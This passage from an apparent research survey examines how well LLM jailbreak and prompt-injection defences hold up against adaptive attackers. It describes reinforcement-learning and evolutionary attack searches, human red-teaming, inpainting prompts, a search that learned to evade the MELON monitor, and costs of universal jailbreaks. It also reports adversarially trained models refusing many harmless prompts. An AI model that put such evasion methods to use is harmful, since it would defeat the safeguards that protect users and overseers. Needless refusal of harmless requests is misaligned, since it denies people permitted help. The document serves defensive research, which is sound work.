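| Human testers | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |

On the three open defences, people had a success rate 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than the union of the automated attacks. The people's successful attempts took 13 to 17 minutes on average, and more than 90% needed more than one message.

The testers' comments show that they adapted to the defences. One noticed that certain words made the circuit-breaker model output gibberish, so replacing those words often worked. Another had relied on a game of reversed meanings against Cygnet, found that LAT was almost immune to it, and changed approach.

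Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the human testers could also hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to succeed with a single message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a contest between people and programs. A better list of known attacks might also have closed much of the 65-point gap, since *MIXAT*'s small test, with different attacks, reached a union rate of 40% against LAT on the same base model.

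### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations released a much larger test, which they published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They attacked 12 defences. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the 12 were near zero, but the new rates were above 90% for most of the 12.

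The team had four kinds of attacker and chose the ones most likely to work on each defence:

- A gradient search, which was GCG in its standard form, with the defence in place. They used it only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes attacks and learns from its scores.
- An evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrites the best earlier attempts without being retrained.
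- People, more than 500 of whom entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and circuit breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other 10 address prompt injection, where the attacker is an outsider rather than the user.

To attack the two jailbreak defences, the team mainly used reinforcement learning. The attacking model had no safety training and was given the section of each defence's paper that explained its method. It wrote a prompt, saw the reply and a score, reflected on them and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 sessions for each request, or 160 attempts, and training then made its more successful approaches more likely. The score combined a classifier's rating of the reply with the probability that the defended model assigned to a harmful answer. An attacker with only a chat window couldn't calculate that probability.

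This attack reached 98% against RPO on HarmBench, and the gradient search reached 96%. However, exposing RPO's weakness hardly required an adaptive attack, since old human-written jailbreaks broke it on every request in *MIXAT*'s tests. The example Nasr and colleagues give of a successful attack on RPO also uses an old idea, presenting the request as research for a thriller.

Circuit breakers better illustrate what adaptation can do. They had held up well against lists of automated attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against them on 100% of requests.

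| Test of circuit breakers | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Average over the developers' ten test conditions on Llama 3 | 3.8% |
| At least one of six automated attacks (Li and colleagues) | 8.3% |
| Human testers (Li and colleagues) | 51.7% |
| Up to 10,000 random rewordings (Hughes and colleagues) | 52% |
| Improved embedding attack (Schwinn and Geisler) | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning (Nasr and colleagues) | 100% |

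These tests differ in their requests, in the number of attempts and in what the attacker could see, so small differences between rows mean little. The reinforcement learning attack's 100% success rate shows that circuit breakers couldn't stop it, but not whether they made it slower or more expensive.

The prompt-injection results help answer that question because they include models without a defence. They come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The team compared AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the evolutionary search, which was allowed up to 800 queries for each of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker goal.

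| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed template | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
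| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a defence tested on that model with only that template would get a perfect score even if it did nothing.

Some defences held up better against the search than others. Spotlighting, which marks trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it, cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, but had no effect on Gemini. PIGuard, a filter, lowered the rate on both models, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

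One of their experiments comes close to isolating how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. The defence, MELON, runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. Without any information about MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on a Llama model. When the team gave the attacking model a description of how MELON worked, it wrote instructions that took effect only in the real run, and the success rate rose 19 points to 95%.

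The team compared people in the competition with the search on 29 prompt injection scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded on every scenario.

That 100% combines the successes of as many as several hundred people, while the search ran only once on each scenario. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded on 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Nasr and colleagues point out that results varied a lot between runs of the search, so several runs would probably have narrowed the gap. There is good evidence that a crowd of people finds weaknesses a single search misses, but only weak evidence that a typical expert beats the search.

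### Learning from refusals, or just trying again?

An adaptive attacker usually makes many attempts, and at least one of many attempts is more likely to succeed than a single attempt, even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. To measure what learning from feedback adds, a tester has to give adaptive and non-adaptive attackers the same number of attempts.

Jain and colleagues tested adaptive attackers in part of their benchmark. They pitted models against each other in 945 contests across 21 scenarios, most of them about prompt injection or leaking private data. The attacking model had up to 15 rounds and kept a record of earlier attempts and replies, while the defending model started afresh each time.

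If only the first round counts, the attack success rate was 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. After 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising. (These are the figures in the July 2026 version. In the abstract for the ICML conference, Jain and colleagues give a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.)

This comparison mixes the effect of feedback with that of 14 extra attempts. To separate them, the researchers took three scenarios and gave the attacker 15 attempts with or without a memory of what had happened. It won 13 of 36 contests with memory and none without. The test covered only three scenarios, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

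Memory also helps the defender. In another experiment on three scenarios, the attack succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the defending model had no access to earlier attempts and in 31.5% when it did.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) suggests the opposite. It gave an attacking model ten turns to jailbreak a target and showed it whether its previous attempts had worked. The attacker did worse than ten independent repeats of the first turn should have done, according to the paper's calculation. That calculation gives every run the same chance of success, so it overestimates repetition if some runs face harder requests than others, but the feedback still brought no obvious benefit.

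The two results may be compatible. The Gemini team's attacker succeeded on about 20% of first attempts. At that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts should succeed 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% of the time, which leaves little room for feedback to improve the result. Jain and colleagues' attacker almost never succeeded on its first attempt, so repetition alone did not help. Feedback probably matters most when a defence stops nearly every first attempt.

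Researchers can also adapt the attacker before the attack starts. The Gemini researchers used an automated search to improve the attacking model's instructions, which raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%.

### Three Claude models in 2026

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared feedback-driven and static attacks on three much newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classified the reply as harmful.

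| Attack | Uses the target's replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (some topics only) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| PAP (persuasion) | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Six fixed disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates are shares of attempts, not of requests. For TAP and PAP the two are the same, because each request got one attempt. With the six disguises, which include encodings and role-play, each request got six attempts, so the share of requests broken could be higher than the table suggests. But even if every success came on a different request, that share would be only 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5.

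TAP and PAIR account for 76% of confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 92% of those against Fable 5. Franco gives higher shares, 94% and 97%, but these include PAP, which doesn't use the target's replies.

Feedback can't explain the whole difference. A single TAP attempt covers several rounds of prompts, while an attempt with a fixed disguise is one prompt. Of the TAP successes that Franco traces by step, just over half came at the first step with both Fable 5 (247 of 477) and Fable 5.1 (364 of 670), before TAP had any replies to learn from. Much of TAP's advantage over the fixed disguises must therefore come from having a language model write a new disguise for each request.

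Fable 5.1 was nearly as vulnerable to PAP, a persuasion attack that makes one attempt and gets no feedback, as it was to TAP. TAP's adaptive search added about one percentage point. Franco used the same attacking model for both attacks on Fable 5.1 but a different one for the other two models, so the results are easier to compare between attacks on Fable 5.1 than between models.

The results for Fable 5 also depend on the kind of test. *AI Security Leaderboard* ran 1,500 static combinations of techniques on the model and found no *universal jailbreak*, which it defines as an attack that works on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. TAP nevertheless got harmful answers to 5% of Franco's requests. The two results are compatible because TAP needs only a prompt that works for a single request, and Franco's requests cover many subjects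 that are less dangerous.

### How much effort should a defence withstand?

One objection is that almost any defence will fail if the attacker has enough time, skill and computing power. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues in detail that real attackers have limited budgets and choose attacks that are worth the effort, so a defence can succeed by making attacks take more effort than they are worth. Computer security has long measured this as the *work factor*, the effort needed to break a system.

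Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence and not the limits of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take too much computation. In cryptography, "too much" means more than current technology can supply, whereas an attacker might break a language-model defence with a day on a cluster of graphics processors.

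The objection is weaker still for prompt injection, because successful evolutionary searches took a reported median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The reinforcement-learning attack on RPO and circuit breakers was more demanding because it involved training a language model, so the objection has more force there.

Measuring cost would still give a fuller picture than a success rate alone. *TRACE* (2026) proposes a simple measure:

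cost per success = average effort per behaviour ÷ ASR

The defence's robustness index is the average number of queries per success against the defended model, divided by the same figure for the undefended model. Suppose an attack uses ten queries per behaviour on the undefended model and succeeds on half the behaviours. It then needs 20 queries per success. If it uses 30 queries per behaviour on the defended model and succeeds on 10%, it needs 300 queries per success, and the index is 15.

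Ehghaghi and colleagues count computation instead of queries, since one step of GCG can need over a hundred times as much computation as sending a prompt. They measure the average computation an attack has used per request by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests. For the final version of Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, this was 504 trillion operations with GCG, 72 trillion with PAIR and 26 trillion with a set of simple templates. An attacker would presumably use the templates, so the amount of computation GCG needs doesn't protect the model.

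The choice of attack can also reverse the conclusion about a defence. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B harder to break with PAIR but easier to break with GCG. The number of operations PAIR needed rose from 31 to 45 trillion. GCG had never succeeded on half of the requests within its ten steps before the training, but afterwards it did so using 189 trillion operations.

Testers who measure how much effort an attack takes still need to try several attacks, including adaptive ones. A system's protection depends on the effort required by the easiest attack that works. A test can only put an upper limit on that effort, because someone may find an easier attack, as Hughes and colleagues did when they added a prefix to their random rewordings.

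The computing time in these tests is also small in absolute terms. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. That might put off a casual user but would hardly deter anyone with a serious purpose.

Cost per request can also mislead if an attacker pays once and reuses the result. *AI Security Leaderboard* therefore estimates the price of finding a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, it put this at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it gives only a minimum price for those models. That minimum is based on a random search through the leaderboard's own static techniques, and an attacker who adapts to the model might pay less.

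## Does training on several attacks close the gap?

An attacker only needs the easiest attack that works, so a defence has to make all of them harder. Training against a single attack isn't enough, since persuasion still got past R2D2 and suffixes got past PAP-AT. Training on several attacks works well against the usual list, bringing the union success rate down to 25% or less on most of the models tested. But when an outside group retested two models trained this way, using a kind of prompt that wasn't on the list, about three-quarters of the harmful requests got through.

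### The attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training tries to solve a *min-max problem*:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for a harmful request, and N(x) for the set of attacked versions of x that the training considers. The loss L is high when the model answers an attacked version x′ harmfully and low when it refuses. The inner maximum is a search for the version the model handles worst. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that the model refuses even that version.

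In practice, N(x) is far too large to search, so the training program runs a quick attack that finds a bad case rather than the worst one. Even an exact solution would guarantee nothing about attacks outside N(x). The attack used in training therefore determines what the model learns to refuse. It also largely determines how much computation training takes, as a comparison by Yu and colleagues shows. A forward pass runs the model on a text, and a backward pass computes the gradients.

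| Method | What the attack changes during training | Forward / backward passes per update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | Nothing | 1 / 1 |
| R2D2 | A suffix made of real tokens | 2,566 / 6 |
| PAP-AT | The wording of the request | not measured |
| CAT | The embeddings of the request | 11 / 11 |
| LAT | The vectors in the model's inner layers | 11 / 11 |
| ReFAT | The refusal feature, which it removes | 1.5 / 1 |

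Yu and colleagues built ReFAT (refusal feature adversarial training) on their claim that jailbreaks share one mechanism. For a random share of the harmful requests, the training program deletes the refusal feature from the model's vectors and trains the model to refuse anyway. The feature shifts as the parameters change, so the program recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. Deleting the feature simulates an attack, so the program doesn't have to search for one.

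On Mistral 7B, ReFAT cut attack success rates from 63.5% to 16.6% for GCG, from 69.7% to 21.8% for PAIR, from 77.4% to 28.5% for AutoDAN, and from 72.9% to 6.5% for human-written jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues don't report a union rate. Given these figures, it could be anywhere from 28.5% to 73.4%, so ReFAT may have closed most of the gap or little of it. Some GCG suffixes still beat a ReFAT-trained Llama 3 by getting it to use Italian or slang, which are unlike the instructions used to calculate the refusal feature.

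ReFAT seems to increase over-refusal only slightly. The Mistral model still answered 88.4% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 92.4% before. However, the training data included 150 prompts from XSTest, and the test used others from the same set. In the same comparison, a CAT-trained Llama 3 answered 96.6% of the harmless prompts, whereas *MIXAT* reports 48.4% for that method. A few training examples similar to the test prompts may therefore explain much of the good score.

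### MixAT and DualAT

*MIXAT* proposes a method of the same name that combines the attacks used in PAP-AT and CAT. One round of training works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of harmful requests. Half the time, it replaces them with persuasive rewordings, using strategies drawn at random from PAP's list of 40.
2. It converts the text to embeddings and searches for ten steps for a small perturbation that makes the harmful answer more likely.
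3. It updates the model with the same three losses as R2D2, so that the model learns to refuse despite the perturbation and stays useful.

The important choice is to perturb requests that are already reworded. If R(x) is the set of rewordings and δ a perturbation no longer than ε, the batches with rewordings cover

N(x) = { x′ + δ, where x′ is in R(x) }

A simpler variant, DualAT, alternates between the two attacks. One batch contains rewordings without perturbations, and another contains perturbed plain requests. The model therefore trains only on R(x) ∪ { x + δ }, and never on requests that are both reworded and perturbed.

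The table shows, as percentages, the union success rate on the usual 40 HarmBench behaviours and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model still answers. The CAT models are versions that the researchers retrained themselves.

| Training | Zephyr 7B: union | Harmless answered | Llama 3 8B: union | Harmless answered | Qwen2.5 14B: union | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 100.0 | 98.8 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
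| CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 92.5 | 52.4 |
| PAP-AT | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 | 85.0 | 71.6 |
| DualAT | 22.5 | 47.2 | 37.5 | 32.8 | not run | not run |
| MixAT | 15.0 | 74.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 15.0 | 40.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 7.5 | 56.4 | 15.0 | 47.6 | 5.0 | 46.8 |

On Zephyr, MixAT left six of the 40 behaviours (15%) open to at least one attack. (The paper's text gives five, or 12.5%, but attacking the same model three times produced rates of 12.5%, 15% and 17.5%, so the difference is within the variation between runs.) On the larger Qwen2.5 32B, the union rate was 7.5% with MixAT, compared with 100% with PAP-AT. MixAT's worst result was on Mistral 7B, where 52.5% of the behaviours remained open.

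Combining the attacks seems to work better than alternating them. The table alone is weak evidence, since MixAT and DualAT differ by three behaviours on Zephyr and five on Llama 3. But the researchers also varied the share of batches containing rewordings from 10% to 90%, and MixAT had the lower union rate at eight of the nine settings. DualAT was far more sensitive to this share, and its union rate ranged from 15% to 72.5%.

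GCG remained the main weakness. On Llama 3, it succeeded on 22.5% of behaviours against MixAT, compared with 7.5% against CAT alone, so adding persuasion to the training may have weakened protection against suffixes. Using GCG suffixes in a tenth of the batches reduced GCG's success rate to 2.5%. Training then took about eight times as long, even though the suffix search ran for only 100 steps instead of the usual 500. For Zephyr, the estimated cost rose from about $11 to $80, still much less than the $192 for R2D2.

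Updating the attacks as the model changes during training also matters. A static version of MixAT generated all its training attacks in advance, against the original model. The union rate rose from 15% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 55% on Llama 3, where PAIR's successes rose from one to twelve. By the end of training, the model has changed so much that the old perturbations are no longer close to the worst case.

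The low rates don't seem to depend on which 40 behaviours were chosen. In the larger check on 240 behaviours, which left out GCG, Zephyr's union rate was 6.7% with MixAT and 56.2% with CAT.

### How much of this is over-refusal?

MixAT's Llama 3 model answers 40% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and refuses the rest, which would frustrate users. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model does little better, answering 47.2%.

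General caution alone is unlikely to explain the low union rates. On Llama 3, CAT refuses nearly as many harmless prompts as MixAT but lets through more than three times as many harmful behaviours. Over-refusal also can't be specific to training on several attacks, because CAT trains on only one.

How much helpfulness a model loses depends partly on luck. When the researchers trained Zephyr with MixAT three times, changing only the random seed, the model answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless prompts. The union rate was 12.5% each time. They couldn't explain the variation, but it means a developer could train several versions and keep the least restrictive one.

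Another result suggests a possible cause of the over-refusal. When every batch contained rewordings and none contained plain requests, the Zephyr model answered 93.6% of the harmless prompts, with a union rate of 12.5%. PAP-AT never trains on plain requests either, and it also causes little over-refusal on this model. XSTest's prompts are short questions with an alarming word in them, so they resemble plain harmful requests much more than they resemble PAP's long, polite rewordings. Training a model to refuse perturbed plain requests may therefore teach it to refuse anything short and alarming. Leaving plain requests out has a drawback, though, as the model then complied with 7.5% of undisguised harmful requests. Results also vary so much between seeds that a single run can't show whether this explanation is right.

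### An outside retest

MixAT's union rate covers a fixed list of attacks, including PAP, which MixAT also trains on. Several of the others, including PAIR and TAP, also produce persuasive prose. A stricter test would add something unfamiliar. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on the public versions of MixAT that include GCG training.

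The additional attack, *inpainting*, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill a gap anywhere in a text instead of only continuing from the end. The attacker supplies the beginning of a harmful answer and has the model fill in prompts that could plausibly have come before it. These prompts read like ordinary text, and they transfer well between models because no search has tuned them to a particular one.

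| Attack on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours (Hu and colleagues) | MixAT with GCG, Llama 3 8B | MixAT with GCG, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4% | 5% |
| PAIR | 3% | 2% |
| 1,000 random rewordings (Best-of-N) | 2% | 0% |
| 1,000 replies to the plain request | 1% | 0% |
| Inpainting | 77% | 75% |
| At least one of the five | 77% | 75% |

Without inpainting, the retest would have agreed with the developers' figures of 15% and 5%, since the success rates of the other four attacks add up to at most 10% and 7%. Inpainting, a new kind of attack, raised the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded to three-quarters.

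The number of attempts explains part of this. Inpainting used a set of 1,024 prompts, apparently for each behaviour, and counted a success if any of them worked. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of one in 700 would be enough:

1 − (1 − 1/700)¹⁰²⁴ = 77%

But random rewording had about as many attempts and hardly ever succeeded, so the kind of prompt must matter too. The judge's false alarms on ordinary refusals can't be the main reason, because they would also have raised the success rates of the two other attacks with 1,000 attempts.

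Hu and colleagues suspect that MixAT fails because it trains on attacks tuned to a particular model. That explanation fits GCG better than PAP, whose rewordings don't depend on the target model and make up a much larger part of MixAT's training. A simpler explanation is that people can phrase a request in far more ways than PAP's 40 strategies produce.

The paper's own method, DAT (distributional adversarial training), uses the diffusion model to write training prompts and then perturbs their embeddings, as CAT does. It starts with 1,000 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour and keeps the 16 most effective. Inpainting later succeeded 22% of the time against a model trained on the 16 most effective prompts, but 61% of the time against one trained on the 16 least effective.

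On Llama 3, training on the diffusion prompts alone left a union rate of 88%, because random rewording still worked. Perturbing embeddings alone also left 88%, because inpainting still worked. DAT combines the two and had a union rate of 36% on Llama 3 and 18% on Qwen2.5 14B. MixAT had similar success with a different pair of attacks. The evidence for DAT has the same weakness as MixAT's, since DAT trained on the kind of prompt that accounted for most of the successful attacks in its own test. Like MixAT, DAT refuses more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts.

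### Other methods from 2026

Some researchers keep the same attacks but change how the model learns from them. WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026), gives more weight to the training examples that the model handles worst. An example with loss L has a weight proportional to exp(L/τ). An example with a loss of 3 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 1 if τ is 1, but only 1.2 times as much if τ is 10. WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

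Adding WARDEN to MixAT on Llama 3 lowered GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 5% (from five behaviours to two). But Zhang and colleagues tested only plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They left out PAIR, TAP and PAP, the most successful attacks against CAT on this model in *MIXAT*. In their test, CAT without WARDEN already had an average attack success rate of 6.25%, far below its union rate in *MIXAT*'s fuller test. A model trained with one version of WARDEN had an average rate of zero but answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) reports similarly modest gains for another variant of CAT, mostly against suffix attacks.

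A more ambitious approach replaces the fixed attack in the loop with a second model that learns. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) first teach an attacking model 20 ways to rewrite a request. They then alternate between training the defender to refuse the attacker's rewrites and training the attacker to get past the improved defender. The attacker began to combine techniques, for instance by adding a translation to a role-play. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) trains one model as both attacker and defender.

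MAGIC avoids the over-refusal that comes with MixAT. Its version of Qwen2.5 7B answered 94.5% of harmless XSTest prompts, about the same as before training. On WildGuardTest, a set of ready-made adversarial prompts, the attack success rate fell from 36.5% to 2.3%, although the judge was the same model that supplied the training rewards. Attacks run directly against the defended model succeeded much more often. PAIR still succeeded on 25.3% of HarmBench requests, TAP on 35.6%, and a later version of AutoDAN on 54.7%, so the union rate is at least that high. A multi-turn attack with ten strategies per request succeeded on 85.4%, down from 94.9%.

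Wen and colleagues also prove that at the equilibrium of their game the defender never gives an unsafe answer. The theorem assumes a defender that gives the best possible response to every prompt, and they acknowledge that finding such a defender is generally intractable. The learning attacker may mainly have helped the model stay useful. When they trained the model against a frozen attacker instead, fewer WildJailbreak prompts got through (12.7% rather than 19.8%), but the model answered only 81.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

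### Has any method survived an adaptive attacker?

Nobody appears to have published an attack designed specifically for MixAT, ReFAT or DAT. The tests of MixAT reran generic attacks such as GCG and PAIR on the defended models but did not redesign the attacks. *MIXAT* acknowledges that adversarial training remains vulnerable to attackers who devise strategies outside the training set. Inpainting succeeded against MixAT without being adapted to it.

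The best result against an adaptive attacker comes from OpenAI and concerns prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacking model against many defending models at once. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks, but with a varied group it had to look for each model's particular weakness. OpenAI then used the attacker's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

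In scenarios that neither model had trained on, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but on average fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. This test was much harder than replaying old prompts, and it excluded the deployed model's additional protections. But the rate counts attempts, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke could be higher. GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red, and Wallace and colleagues note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Against stored attacks chosen for their strength, and in unfamiliar datasets and types of task, GPT-5.6 defended successfully between just over 50% and 89% of the time.

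## Does stacking several defences close the gap?

A developer can put several defences around a model instead of training it to withstand more attacks. One filter might check the user's message and another the model's reply, with the model's own refusal training in between. A harmful request has to get past every layer, and one layer may catch what another misses. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses the term for the company's own safeguards.

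The argument holds only if the layers fail on different inputs. If two filters miss exactly the same prompts, the second adds computation without blocking any more attacks.

### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that a share p₁ of attacking prompts gets past one layer and a share p₂ gets past another. Let r be the correlation between the two kinds of failure, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the layers always fail together. The share of prompts that gets past both layers is

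joint breach rate = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 20% of prompts and fail independently, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of prompts. With a correlation of r = 0.62 between their failures, both miss 0.04 + 0.62 × 0.16, or about 14%. A designer who assumed independence would expect less than a third of the breaches that occur.

Even so, letting 14% of the prompts through is better than letting 20% through. The second layer would stop about 30% of the prompts that got past the first, compared with 80% if the two were independent. Correlation makes another layer less useful, but the new layer still helps unless it misses everything the old one misses.

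Real layers seem to fail more independently when they work in different ways. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% of them and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, both checks would have missed the same 1.4% of actions, close to the actual 1.3%. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% would have shared 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they shared 5.2%, so r was about 0.43.

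A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to the combined defence. Extra rules cut the rule layer's misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. Nobody was trying to evade the checks in this test, and Yang warns that someone familiar with the rules could word a harmful action to evade them all.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Anthropic's filters against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal vectors, with separate classifiers that read the conversation. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with one classifier's also stopped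 more attacks than averaging two classifiers' scores, even though the probe takes almost no computation to run.

### Seven safeguards around one model

It is easy to measure the wrong correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities:

- *Shared behaviours*: whether separate attacks on two defences break the same behaviours, possibly with different prompts.
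- *Shared prompts*: whether the same prompt gets past both defences. This is the r in the formula.
- *The assembled stack*: how often an attacker gets past all the layers when attacking them together.

Knowing one of these isn't enough to work out the others. An attacker might elicit a harmful behaviour from a model behind a perplexity filter with a fluent prompt, and elicit the same behaviour behind a classifier with a harmless-looking prompt, without finding one that gets past both defences.

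Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, then repeated the tests on Llama 2 7B, which refuses far more readily. Their main attack was a genetic search similar to AutoDAN. The search took each safeguard into account, and they ran it three times per safeguard on the 100 behaviours in JailbreakBench. They also tried a language-model attacker similar to PAIR.

The guard in the table is a classifier that checks both the prompt and the reply. The aggregator sends the model several randomly altered copies of the prompt and returns a reply that represents the majority. The two probes read different layers of the model, and the token check looks for unusual text without using a model.

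| Safeguard on Vicuna 7B (Alotaibi and Ahmed) | ASR, genetic search | ASR, language-model attacker | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Guard | 3% | 19% | 26% |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Perplexity filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Token check | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| System prompt urging refusal | 75% | 7% | 39% |

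Against the genetic search, the guard provided nearly all the protection. Against the language-model attacker, it let through 19% of behaviours, only slightly fewer than the 22% with no safeguard. The language model achieved this with far fewer attempts, testing a median of 24 candidate prompts per behaviour while the genetic search tested 720. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the difference to how the prompts are written. The genetic search combines stock sentences that the guard flags as a jailbreak, whereas the language model rewrites the request to look harmless.

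The system prompt, by contrast, made no difference to the genetic search but cut the language-model attacker's success to 7%. It also caused many more refusals. A tester who used only the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the prompt.

### Do the safeguards share weaknesses?

Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that don't include the guard, the correlation between the behaviours broken ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These safeguards may therefore share weaknesses.

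To check this, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the same attack on the undefended model. The behaviours broken in one run correlated with those broken in another at 0.62 on average, with the three comparisons ranging from 0.56 to 0.66. Only five pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.62, by at most 0.026, which is well within the noise. No pair can therefore be distinguished from the level the attack produces by itself.

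The safeguards still aren't independent, because some behaviours are easier to break than others whichever safeguard is used. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour broke without any safeguard, the average correlation among these pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. The remaining correlation could reflect shared weaknesses, but their experiment is too small to determine whether it does.

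The 0.62 in the worked example is this control figure. It illustrates the formula but was not measured as r for any pair of layers, because it describes behaviours.

To measure r, they gave every safeguard the same 800 attacking prompts. The perplexity filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, the token check blocked seven and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Two safeguards that never block anything have a correlation of 1, because each leaves the model unchanged. So r can be high because two safeguards share a blind spot or because neither has any effect, and a tester needs results from the undefended model to tell the difference.

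A high block rate can also be misleading. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but hardly any of those 514 would have succeeded without the probe.

### The stack as a whole

The genetic search succeeded in 2.3% of attempts on Vicuna with all seven safeguards in place, compared with 3.0% with the guard alone. The difference is too small to show that the other six helped. The 2.3% shouldn't be taken as a measure of the stack's strength against attacks in general, given how the guard fared against the language-model attacker.

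Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the six remaining safeguards together, without the guard. The search succeeded in 57.3% of attempts, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone and 74% with no defence. Stacking the six therefore gave some protection, but less than a designer would have expected from testing each one separately. In those separate tests, only 47.3% of behaviours got past all six safeguards.

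They attribute this shortfall to interactions between the layers, but chance in the search could explain much of it. A search sometimes misses a behaviour it could have broken, so fewer behaviours count as broken when each must break in several runs. For two runs on the undefended model, with a 74% success rate and a correlation of 0.62, the formula gives only about 67% of behaviours breaking in both. The four pairs of safeguards they tested show gaps of about this size. Based on separate tests, 59% to 67% of behaviours were expected to break, but 66% to 76% broke against the assembled pairs, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone.

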